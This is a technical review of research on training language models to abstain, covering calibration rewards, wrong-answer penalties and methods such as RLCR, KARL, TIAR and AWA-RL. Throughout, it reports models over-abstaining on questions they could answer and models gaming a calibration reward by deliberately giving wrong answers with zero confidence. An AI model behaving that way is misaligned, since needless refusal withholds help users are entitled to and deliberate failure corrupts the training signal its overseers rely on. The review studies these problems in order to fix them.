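Wei and colleagues report an even higher abstention rate for R-Tuning on GSM8K, but it is harder to interpret. After R-Tuning on CRAG questions, Llama's correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, and its abstentions rose from 0.7% to 91.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions also reduced its correct answers, to 16.3%, and the other 83.7% were wrong. If R-Tuning damaged the model's math ability to a similar degree, abstaining on most of these problems was reasonable, even though the model could have solved them before the training.

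Gao and colleagues argue that models trained with supervised methods memorize particular patterns of refusal instead of learning when to abstain. This fits the ARC-Challenge results, where the models carried their refusals over to a different kind of question that they could usually answer. The labels also stay fixed during training, so they can become outdated as the model's knowledge changes.

The wording of the labels may add to the problem. "I don't know" is the same for every question, while correct answers differ. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and divides the remaining 60% equally among three possible answers. In testing, both groups always took the most likely output, so this model would abstain every time, despite a 60% probability of answering. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the results.

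Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced the answers in only 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four open models with abstentions. The models then abstained on more unanswerable questions. The increase was larger when the researchers chose examples by their estimated influence on abstention than when they chose them at random. Their main measure covers only questions with no reliable answer, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers the models lost.

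## Does rewarding stated confidence avoid the problem?

A model can also be trained to answer every question and state its confidence, with a reward that depends on both. It can't abstain during training, so it can't learn to abstain on everything, and it keeps getting feedback on whether its answers are right. After training, a program withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below the answer threshold. With a wrong-answer penalty of 3, for example, users see only answers with a stated confidence of at least 75%.

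Rewarding stated confidence removes one cause of over-abstention, but others remain. The program will withhold good answers if the model's confidence is too low. A badly designed reward can also teach the model to give up by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero.

### How a score can make honesty pay

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

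A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated confidence once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. A common proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better, so a reward can use 1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

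Suppose the answer has a chance *q* of being right. The average squared gap is then

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)²

The model can't change the first term by changing its stated confidence. The second is zero only when *c* equals *q*, so honesty gives the highest average reward, 1 − *q*(1 − *q*). On a question with *q* = 0.3, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, stating 90% gives 0.43, and stating 0% gives 0.70.

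Squaring the gap between confidence and outcome is essential. If the reward subtracted the unsquared gap, the model would score best on this question by reporting zero confidence, and it would learn to exaggerate its doubts.

### Why calibration alone pays for giving up

The Brier score rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly, but not for trying to answer correctly. An honest attempt at the question above earns 0.79, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1, because the model has predicted its own failure perfectly. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever an honest attempt could turn out either right or wrong.

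*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can learn to effectively abstain when it is rewarded only for the accuracy of its stated confidence. The researchers took a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained with a binary reward, which answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated.

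In a second version, the researchers applied the reward only to the text after the answer, where the model analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%.

A bonus for correct answers, α, can also make effort worthwhile. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes

α*q* + 1 − *q*(1 − *q*)

while deliberate failure still earns 1.

| Chance of being right | No bonus | α = 1 | α = 2 |
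|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate failure) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

On the question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt now beats deliberate failure by 0.09 when α is 1 and by 0.39 when α is 2.

### How large does the bonus need to be?

Damani and colleagues set the bonus α to 1 in their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They prove that, for any given answer, stating the true chance of being right maximizes the average reward. They also prove that, among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average. With this bonus, the average reward for an honest attempt is 1 + *q*², which rises with *q*.

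Che and colleagues propose the same kind of reward to fix abstention collapse, but argue that α must be greater than 1. The results are compatible because they address different questions. The RLCR proof identifies the best answer and confidence for a model to give. Che and colleagues ask whether a small improvement in accuracy always raises the reward, which matters because training changes the model in small steps.

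The slope of 1 + *q*² is 2*q*, which approaches zero as *q* does. With α = 2, the average reward is 1 + *q* + *q*², whose slope is always at least 1. For a model with a 1% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.0001 more than deliberate failure with the smaller bonus and 0.0101 more with the larger one.

If the model states zero confidence and the bonus for correctness, α, is 1, correct and wrong answers earn the same total reward. A correct answer earns the bonus of 1 but nothing for calibration, and a wrong answer earns 1 for calibration but no bonus. The model therefore has no reason to prefer the correct answer. With α = 2, a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one still earns 1.

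This weakness only affects questions that the model almost never gets right and on which it states almost no confidence. When α is 1 and the model states 10% confidence, a correct answer already earns 0.2 more than a wrong one. Once the model is occasionally right, training also raises its stated confidence, which strengthens the incentive to answer correctly. The argument is a good reason to choose a larger bonus, but it doesn't show that training with a bonus of 1 will fail.

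The choice of scoring rule matters more. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, subtracts −log *c* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. These losses have no upper limit, and no fixed bonus makes effort worthwhile on every question. With a bonus of 1, deliberate failure scores higher than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model chose the invalid answer almost every time when trained with the logarithmic score, and its accuracy was zero. It kept predicting when trained with the Brier score and was right 34.4% of the time.

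The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with it and 62.1% with the Brier score. An incentive to give up therefore does not always lead a model to do so. The results may differ because the game's prompt suggested giving up, while the HotpotQA prompt did not.

### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

For their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The model therefore had to judge how much it could infer from incomplete evidence. They also trained the model on 15,000 math problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models.

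Answers were sorted into ten groups by stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across these groups, weighted by group size. An error of 0.37 means confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The table shows accuracy followed by calibration error.

| Model and training questions | Before training | Two-way reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
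| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% / 0.53 | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.1% / 0.39 | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% / 0.79 | 61.7% / 0.38 | 61.3% / 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% / 0.34 | 62.7% / 0.36 | 61.8% / 0.23 |

RLCR improved calibration in every case and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points compared with the two-way reward. Most of the calibration improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained with the two-way reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that analysis had an error of 0.09.

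The results were weaker on unfamiliar questions. On six datasets outside its training, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the two-way model. An error of 0.21 is still too large for a strict threshold. If a model states 95% confidence but is right 74% of the time, showing its answers loses an average of 1.6 points per question when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 9. RLCR models tended to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a threshold would let through too many errors rather than withhold too many good answers.

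A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that a threshold will be useful. A model that is right on 62% of questions and always states 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would either show all its answers or withhold them all. A threshold helps only if correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50, no better than chance, for the two-way model.

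Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. When they told it never to abstain, it answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, the same as RLCR, so the abstention reward had not damaged its ability to answer. Its calibration error was 0.31, much higher than RLCR's. The comparison didn't measure coverage, so it doesn't show which method would keep more correct answers once abstention was allowed.

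### Training confidence where the penalty caused collapse

Che and colleagues tested confidence training, with a bonus of 2, on the same mostly hard questions that had made their penalized models stop answering.

Their theory predicts that this training will not stall in the same way. The gradient of the expected Brier reward with respect to the stated confidence *c* is 2(*q* − *c*), where *q* is the true chance of being right, so it shrinks only as the confidence approaches that chance. The gradient of the three-way reward instead shrinks as answers become rare.

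In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. The policy trained directly with the penalty answered none. A policy that learned confidence and applied the threshold afterward answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the available points.

The researchers also found that the reward must vary across the whole range of confidence. When they gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the learned confidence moved to the threshold, and performance was never better than with the full Brier score.

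The language-model results moved in the predicted direction. In three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

Before training, the smaller model's coverage was 47% on questions it could get right more than 90% of the time, so the confidence measure was filtering out many good answers. The 43% accuracy must come from a wider set of questions or a different way of prompting, and it is not directly comparable with the earlier forced-answer results.

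These runs are good evidence that confidence training can avoid the collapse, since the penalty had made the same models stop answering within ten steps on the same mixture. But the researchers measured the models' confidence with a linear probe instead of having the models state it in words. The probe is a small trained component that computes a number from the model's internal state after it has processed the question.

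Stated confidence could behave differently because the model has to generate it as text. If the model almost always wrote "0%", it would rarely try another number, and training would have little to reinforce. Che and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect it to be harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident. The RLCR experiments support that expectation, since the models wrote out their confidence and kept their accuracy. However, those models were not trained on a mixture known to make a penalized model collapse.

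### When direct penalty training did better

In its MATH experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, *Honesty over Accuracy* compares the penalty-trained models with one trained on an RLCR-style reward. The researchers withheld the RLCR-style model's answers whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold for a given penalty.

The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. For the confidence-trained model, withheld answers count as abstentions. The last column shows how many more points per 100 problems the penalty-trained model earned.

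| Penalty | Answer threshold | Penalty-trained model | Confidence-trained model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | +18.6 |

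Penalty training and confidence training performed about equally well when the penalty for wrong answers was small, but penalty training did much better at a penalty of 10. At that penalty, the confidence-trained model gave 20.2 fewer correct answers per 100 problems than the penalty-trained model and made about as many errors.

Part of the problem was that the program's stated confidence was too coarse. Raising the threshold from 66.7% to 83.3% hardly changed the results, so almost none of its answers had a confidence in that range. But raising it from 83.3% to 90.9% withheld another 41.4 answers per 100 problems, and about 92% of those were correct. At a penalty of 10, showing them would have added about 6 points.

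That accounts for only about a third of the gap. The penalty-trained model attempted more problems and was right on 95.8% of its attempts, compared with 94.3% for the other model. It was better at choosing which problems to answer, and a lower threshold would not have made the other model better at this.

The researchers show that the two methods would make identical decisions if they produced the same answers and the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. They suggest that penalty training does better in practice because the model has to learn only whether to answer under one penalty. A confidence-trained model has to estimate its chance of success across the whole range, and small mistakes near the threshold can lose many points when wrong answers are heavily penalized. But a confidence-trained model needs only one training run to handle every penalty, while the penalty-trained models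 in the comparison required a separate run for each.

The result shows that confidence training is not always better, but it comes from one base model and one set of problems. It also doesn't test the main advantage of confidence training, because none of these penalized models collapsed. The comparison did not include the logic puzzles on which a penalty of 20 had led to total abstention.

### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

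A threshold works only if stated confidence reflects the chance that an answer is right. Stated confidence might instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight released models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3.

Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". This tested whether the stated confidence better predicted the model's later choice or the correctness of its answer.

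Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. The AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice across 46 combinations of models, questions and prompts. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that a model's output distribution gave to the chosen option, which predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. The estimate will predict its choices perfectly, but it can't predict correctness perfectly, because answers with a 70% chance of being right are still wrong 30% of the time.

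To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a separate willingness to commit. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models because their option probabilities predict correctness less well. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better than those probabilities did.

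Evidence from inside one of the models supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to choose, predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Kumaran also altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with the option probabilities. Shifting the activity toward low confidence made the model abstain more often.

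If stated confidence partly measures willingness to commit, withholding answers below a confidence threshold can still cause over-abstention. An overly cautious model would state low confidence even on questions it usually gets right, and the program applying the threshold would withhold those answers.

Kumaran's experiments did not include training models to state calibrated confidence, so they don't show that this problem would persist after such training. RLCR made stated confidence a better guide to correctness, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, so many correct answers still had lower confidence than wrong ones. Running Kumaran's test on a model before and after RLCR would show whether the training also reduces the separate influence of willingness to commit.

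## How can designers balance abstaining against attempting?

With confidence training, a threshold applied at deployment determines whether the model abstains. To train the model to make that decision itself, a designer has to choose the reward for abstaining.

### A separate reward for abstaining

Abstaining has earned 0 in most of the experiments so far. If it earns *a* instead, answering is better when *q* − λ(1 − *q*) is above *a*, so the answer threshold becomes

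(*a* + λ) / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining raises the threshold from 50% to 65%, and a reward of −0.3 lowers it to 35%. A designer could get the same thresholds with no reward for abstaining and a penalty of about 1.86 or 0.54, respectively. If the reward for abstaining is *a* and the penalty is λ, subtracting *a* from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − *a* gives an equivalent penalty of (λ + *a*)/(1 − *a*). GRPO's advantages don't change under such shifts and rescalings, so a separate reward for abstaining is convenient but has no effect that a designer couldn't get by changing the penalty.

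In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values on medical multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, with a penalty of 1. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B and tested them on about 100 questions. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite | Qwen |
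|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% between two adjacent thresholds in the table, while Qwen's rises gradually. Their starting accuracy may explain the difference. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, which is between those two thresholds. When the threshold is higher than a model's accuracy, answering everything earns less than abstaining on everything, which is the first of Che and colleagues' conditions for collapse. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table.

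With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question and earned 30 points per 100 questions. Under the same scoring, the model trained with a reward of 0 would have earned about 32, so Granite lost very little by always abstaining. The 0.3 reward was poorly suited to such a weak model.

On the MATH competition problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so its samples contained almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. The researchers then added R-Tuning before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" where it had been wrong.

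| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite on MATH, after R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 25.2 / 69.4 / 5.4 |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 29.0 / 58.6 / 12.4 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 21.3 / 33.7 / 44.4 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.6 / 10.1 / 81.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.9 / 2.0 / 96.1 |

The model could now abstain, but it had become much worse at mathematics. In the first row, it attempted nearly every problem and solved about a quarter, compared with half before any training and 66% after reinforcement learning alone. Relabeling a random 30% of the fine-tuning answers hurt its performance less. With a reward of −0.5, the resulting model solved 35% of problems, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%.

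### KARL: punishing abstention on solvable questions

A fixed reward doesn't need adjusting for hard questions if the model already abstains exactly when its chance of success is below the threshold. The reason to vary the reward is that a fixed one can lead the model into the abstention trap during training.

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to avoid this. KARL treats a question as one the model can solve if any response in a sampled group is correct. In that case, correct answers earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If no response is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

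In the group with one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.54 under the ordinary three-way reward and −0.38 under KARL's rule. In a group with five wrong answers and three abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.29 under both.

Because those groups are so common early on, KARL also trains in two stages. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a two-way reward, under which a group of errors and abstentions produces no update. The other half use KARL's rule, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. In the second half of training, every question uses KARL's rule.

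The table compares KARL with the ordinary three-way reward. It shows how many more correct and wrong answers the KARL model gave per 100 questions, and the share of the added answers that were correct.

| Test | Model | More correct | More wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Llama | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60% |
| NaturalQuestions | Qwen | 14.4 | 19.1 | 43% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 6.5 | 2.3 | 74% |
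| TriviaQA | Qwen | 12.5 | 8.8 | 59% |
| BioASQ | Llama | 18.7 | 5.5 | 77% |
| BioASQ | Qwen | 17.8 | 14.8 | 55% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 3.6 | 2.3 | 61% |

In seven of the eight rows, more than half of the added answers were correct, so KARL scored higher even with a penalty of 1. This is good evidence that the three-way models had been over-abstaining. On NaturalQuestions, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 40.6%. It gave more correct answers than before training.

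The exception is Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where KARL earned 2.1 points per 100 questions and the three-way reward 6.8. Gao and colleagues' own measure, Rely, ranks them the other way, at 51.3 for KARL and 26.0 for the three-way reward. With the rates written as fractions, Rely is

(1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × correct

Rely doesn't use a fixed penalty for errors, and it heavily penalizes frequent abstention. On the same test, the untrained Qwen model has a Rely score of 44.9, well above the three-way model's score, although the untrained model made nearly nine times as many errors.

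Most of KARL's gain seems to come from its schedule. When the researchers applied the rule from the start, Llama abstained on 50.0% of questions, got 14.0% wrong and got 36.0% right, only 1.1 percentage points more than with the three-way reward. The training set also has to include hard questions. After KARL training on questions it initially got about 90% right, Llama abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and answered 51.0% wrongly.

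#### How reliable is the test for solvable questions?

One correct sample is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer, and KARL will count the question as solvable in those groups. If the model abstains once and attempts the question seven times, KARL punishes the abstention 52% of the time, even though abstaining is the right choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.11.

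The rule still favors abstaining on that question, because the abstention earns −0.04 on average and an attempt earns −0.8. But it sets a low threshold. When the model attempts nearly everything, an abstention earns 1 if the other seven attempts all fail, so abstaining and attempting are equally good when

(1 − *q*)⁷ = *q*

The solution is a threshold of about 20%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.25. The threshold falls as the group size grows, from about 32% for groups of four to 13% for groups of 16. In the experiments, moving from four to eight responses cut abstentions from 56.8% to 40.6%, as predicted, but moving to 16 did not reduce them further (42.2%).

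The threshold rises as the model abstains more, because fewer attempts remain that could show the question is solvable. When seven of eight responses are abstentions, the threshold is 50%, the same as for any lone attempt under GRPO. If all eight are abstentions, no response is correct and each earns the maximum reward of 1. Abstaining on every question is therefore one of the highest-scoring policies under KARL's rule, and the first stage of training has to prevent the model from adopting it.

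### TIAR: does a changing reward move the threshold?

Pan and colleagues base the value of abstaining on *p*, the success rate among a group's attempts. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. They set the value of abstaining to 1 − 2*p*, so it rises continuously as the question gets harder.

They argue that the ordinary three-way reward sets the threshold for answering at 50% no matter how hard the questions are. Their own reward has the same threshold, since 2*p* − 1 equals 1 − 2*p* only when *p* is 50%, but it changes the size of the gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining.

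| Success rate | Value of attempting | Lead over abstaining, fixed reward of 0 | Lead over abstaining, changing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

Putting this value directly into the reward weakened the signal from correct answers, so the TIAR method adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantages of abstentions after GRPO has computed them. Correct and wrong answers keep their usual advantages.

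TIAR should help on questions the model usually gets right, because it more strongly discourages abstaining on them. But it also increases the incentive to abstain when every attempt fails. In the group with five wrong answers and three abstentions, each abstention's advantage rises from +1.29 to +2.29. Such groups dominate early training on hard questions, so TIAR could make the abstention trap worse there.

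The results are too close to show whether TIAR improves on the three-way reward. On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention on 17 of 31 datasets, and coin flips would do at least that well about a third of the time. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the three-way reward. Adding only 0.3 times the adjustment gave worse results than adding none or all of it. On FreshQA, for example, accuracy fell from 54% to 37%. Pan and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but they ran each setting only once, so chance variation between runs could be larger than TIAR's effect.

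### AWA-RL: correcting excess abstention in search agents

Search agents have a further incentive to abstain early, because searching takes many steps and abstaining takes one. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeded the reward for abstaining.

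With a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, but it abstained on 99.9% of questions. With the same training and a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

Much of this is probably because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so in a group of only errors and abstentions, a tiny reward affects training as much as a large one. The untrained model had not yet learned to search, so groups without a correct answer were probably common.

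Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often a model trained without abstention gets each training question right. It raises any success rate below 5% to 5%, then sets the reward for abstaining to

1 − *p*^γ

where *p* is that success rate and γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. A smaller γ makes abstaining less attractive. The paper describes the break-even point as the success rate at which *p*^γ equals 1 − *p*^γ, which for γ = 0.2 would be about 3%. But a correct answer still earns 1, so an attempt is worth *p* and the real break-even point is where *p* equals 1 − *p*^γ, at about 25%.

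AWA-RL then corrects the reward during training. It calculates how often the model should abstain across a batch, and lowers the reward for every abstention if the actual rate is higher. For example, if the expected rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%, the actual rate is halfway from 30% to 100%, so the reward moves halfway to −1. An abstention that would have earned 0.37 now earns about −0.32, which is less than a wrong answer earns.

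The table gives correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over three benchmarks. In the second column, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of good searching.

| Reward for abstaining | Without prior fine-tuning | With prior fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 99.9 | – |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.0 / 7.9 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 |
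| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 / 29.5 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |

With prior fine-tuning, AWA-RL gave 4.1 more correct answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward of 0.2, and only 0.6 more wrong ones. Without prior fine-tuning, AWA-RL avoided the collapse. The correction across the batch is the more likely reason, since AWA-RL initially gives a reward of up to 0.45 for abstaining on a hard question, nine times the fixed reward that caused the collapse. The correction must happen early, because lowering the reward can't help once every response in every group is an abstention.

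Abstention was hard to control by changing the training questions instead of the reward. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable and the reward remained two-way, the model without prior fine-tuning abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while the fine-tuned model abstained on 1.8%.

### Asking what is missing

An abstention can be more useful if it tells the user what would make the question answerable. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives an example that defines *x* by an equation and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A good response says that *y* is undefined, while a poor one abstains but asks whether *x* has a unique value.

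They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly naming the missing information earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. (Every response could also earn a point for its format.)

This makes a vague abstention a poor bet. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable. Saying only "I don't know" is worthwhile when the model is at least 83% sure that the question is unanswerable. If it can also name what is missing, it needs to be only 60% sure.

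The next table shows the effect of the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions.

| Training | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

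The penalty added 11.1 correct answers per 100 answerable questions and nearly halved the unnecessary abstentions, but the model then missed more unanswerable questions.

The final model still over-abstained somewhat. A version trained without unanswerable questions almost never abstained and got 67.5% of the answerable ones right. Per 100 answerable questions, the final model abstained 19.9 more times than that version and gave 10.3 fewer correct answers, so about half of its extra abstentions probably replaced correct answers. The bonus for naming what was missing modestly raised how often the model did so, from 50.2% to 55.1%. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had already taught much of this skill.

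The method needs training questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable. It also doesn't teach a model to abstain when a question is answerable but the model can't answer it correctly. On such a question, the reward ranks abstaining below any guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

### Passing on or repeating abstained questions

Over-abstention does less harm if the system has another way to handle the questions a model declines. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested a cascade of models trained with wrong-answer penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. Each question goes to the most cautious model first and moves to the next only if that model abstains. On the logic puzzles, the cascade solved 88.1% and got 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 model calls per puzzle. The model trained with no penalty solved about 84% on its own.

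The results on MATH show what each added model contributed.

| Models used, by penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct answers gained per added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | – |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 7.5 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 4.7 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 2.9 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

A designer can use the last column to decide where to stop. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the first four models are worth using and the fifth is not.

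On MATH, though, a single model did nearly as well. The model with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong in one call, compared with 88.5% and 6.9% for the full cascade of four models, which averaged 1.53 calls. A majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalized model got slightly more right (91.1%), but the cascade used about a tenth as many calls.

A cheaper alternative is to ask the same model again. This worked well on the logic puzzles, but the gain on MATH was smaller. With a penalty of 1, allowing up to 16 tries on MATH raised correct answers from 87.6% to 90.3% and took 1.43 calls on average.

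Retrying also undoes good abstentions. Suppose a model answers a question only 5% of the time, and is right in 40% of those cases. If it is retried until it answers, up to 64 times, it has a 96% chance of answering, but that answer still has only a 40% chance of being right. The number of tries therefore affects the balance between errors and abstentions as much as the training penalty does, and designers should set it according to how harmful errors are.

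#### One model for every penalty

Training one model to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt would be simpler than training several models for a cascade. The same researchers tried this on MATH, drawing the penalty for each training example at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The trained model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

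Training can easily lead a model to ignore the penalty stated in the prompt, because the model can still learn a reasonable policy for the average penalty of 3.6. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. According to *Honesty over Accuracy*, a similar model trained by Wu and colleagues in another 2026 study also did not adapt to the stated risk level. Designers who need several thresholds are better off for now with separate models, or with one model that states its confidence.

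### Choosing the penalty from costs

Designers should base the penalty for wrong answers on what errors and abstentions cost in use. Suppose a wrong answer costs $60 to fix. When the model abstains, a person answers the question for $8, and the delay costs the user another $2. A correct answer from the model costs nothing.

An abstention then costs $10, and an answer costs 60 × (1 − *q*) on average. Answering is cheaper when *q* is above 83.3%, which corresponds to a penalty of 5. The general formula is

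λ = (cost of an error / cost of an abstention) − 1

The penalty depends heavily on the human check. If the person checking is wrong 5% of the time, each abstention costs another $3 and the penalty drops to about 3.6. If nobody checks and going without an answer costs the user $30, the penalty drops to 1.

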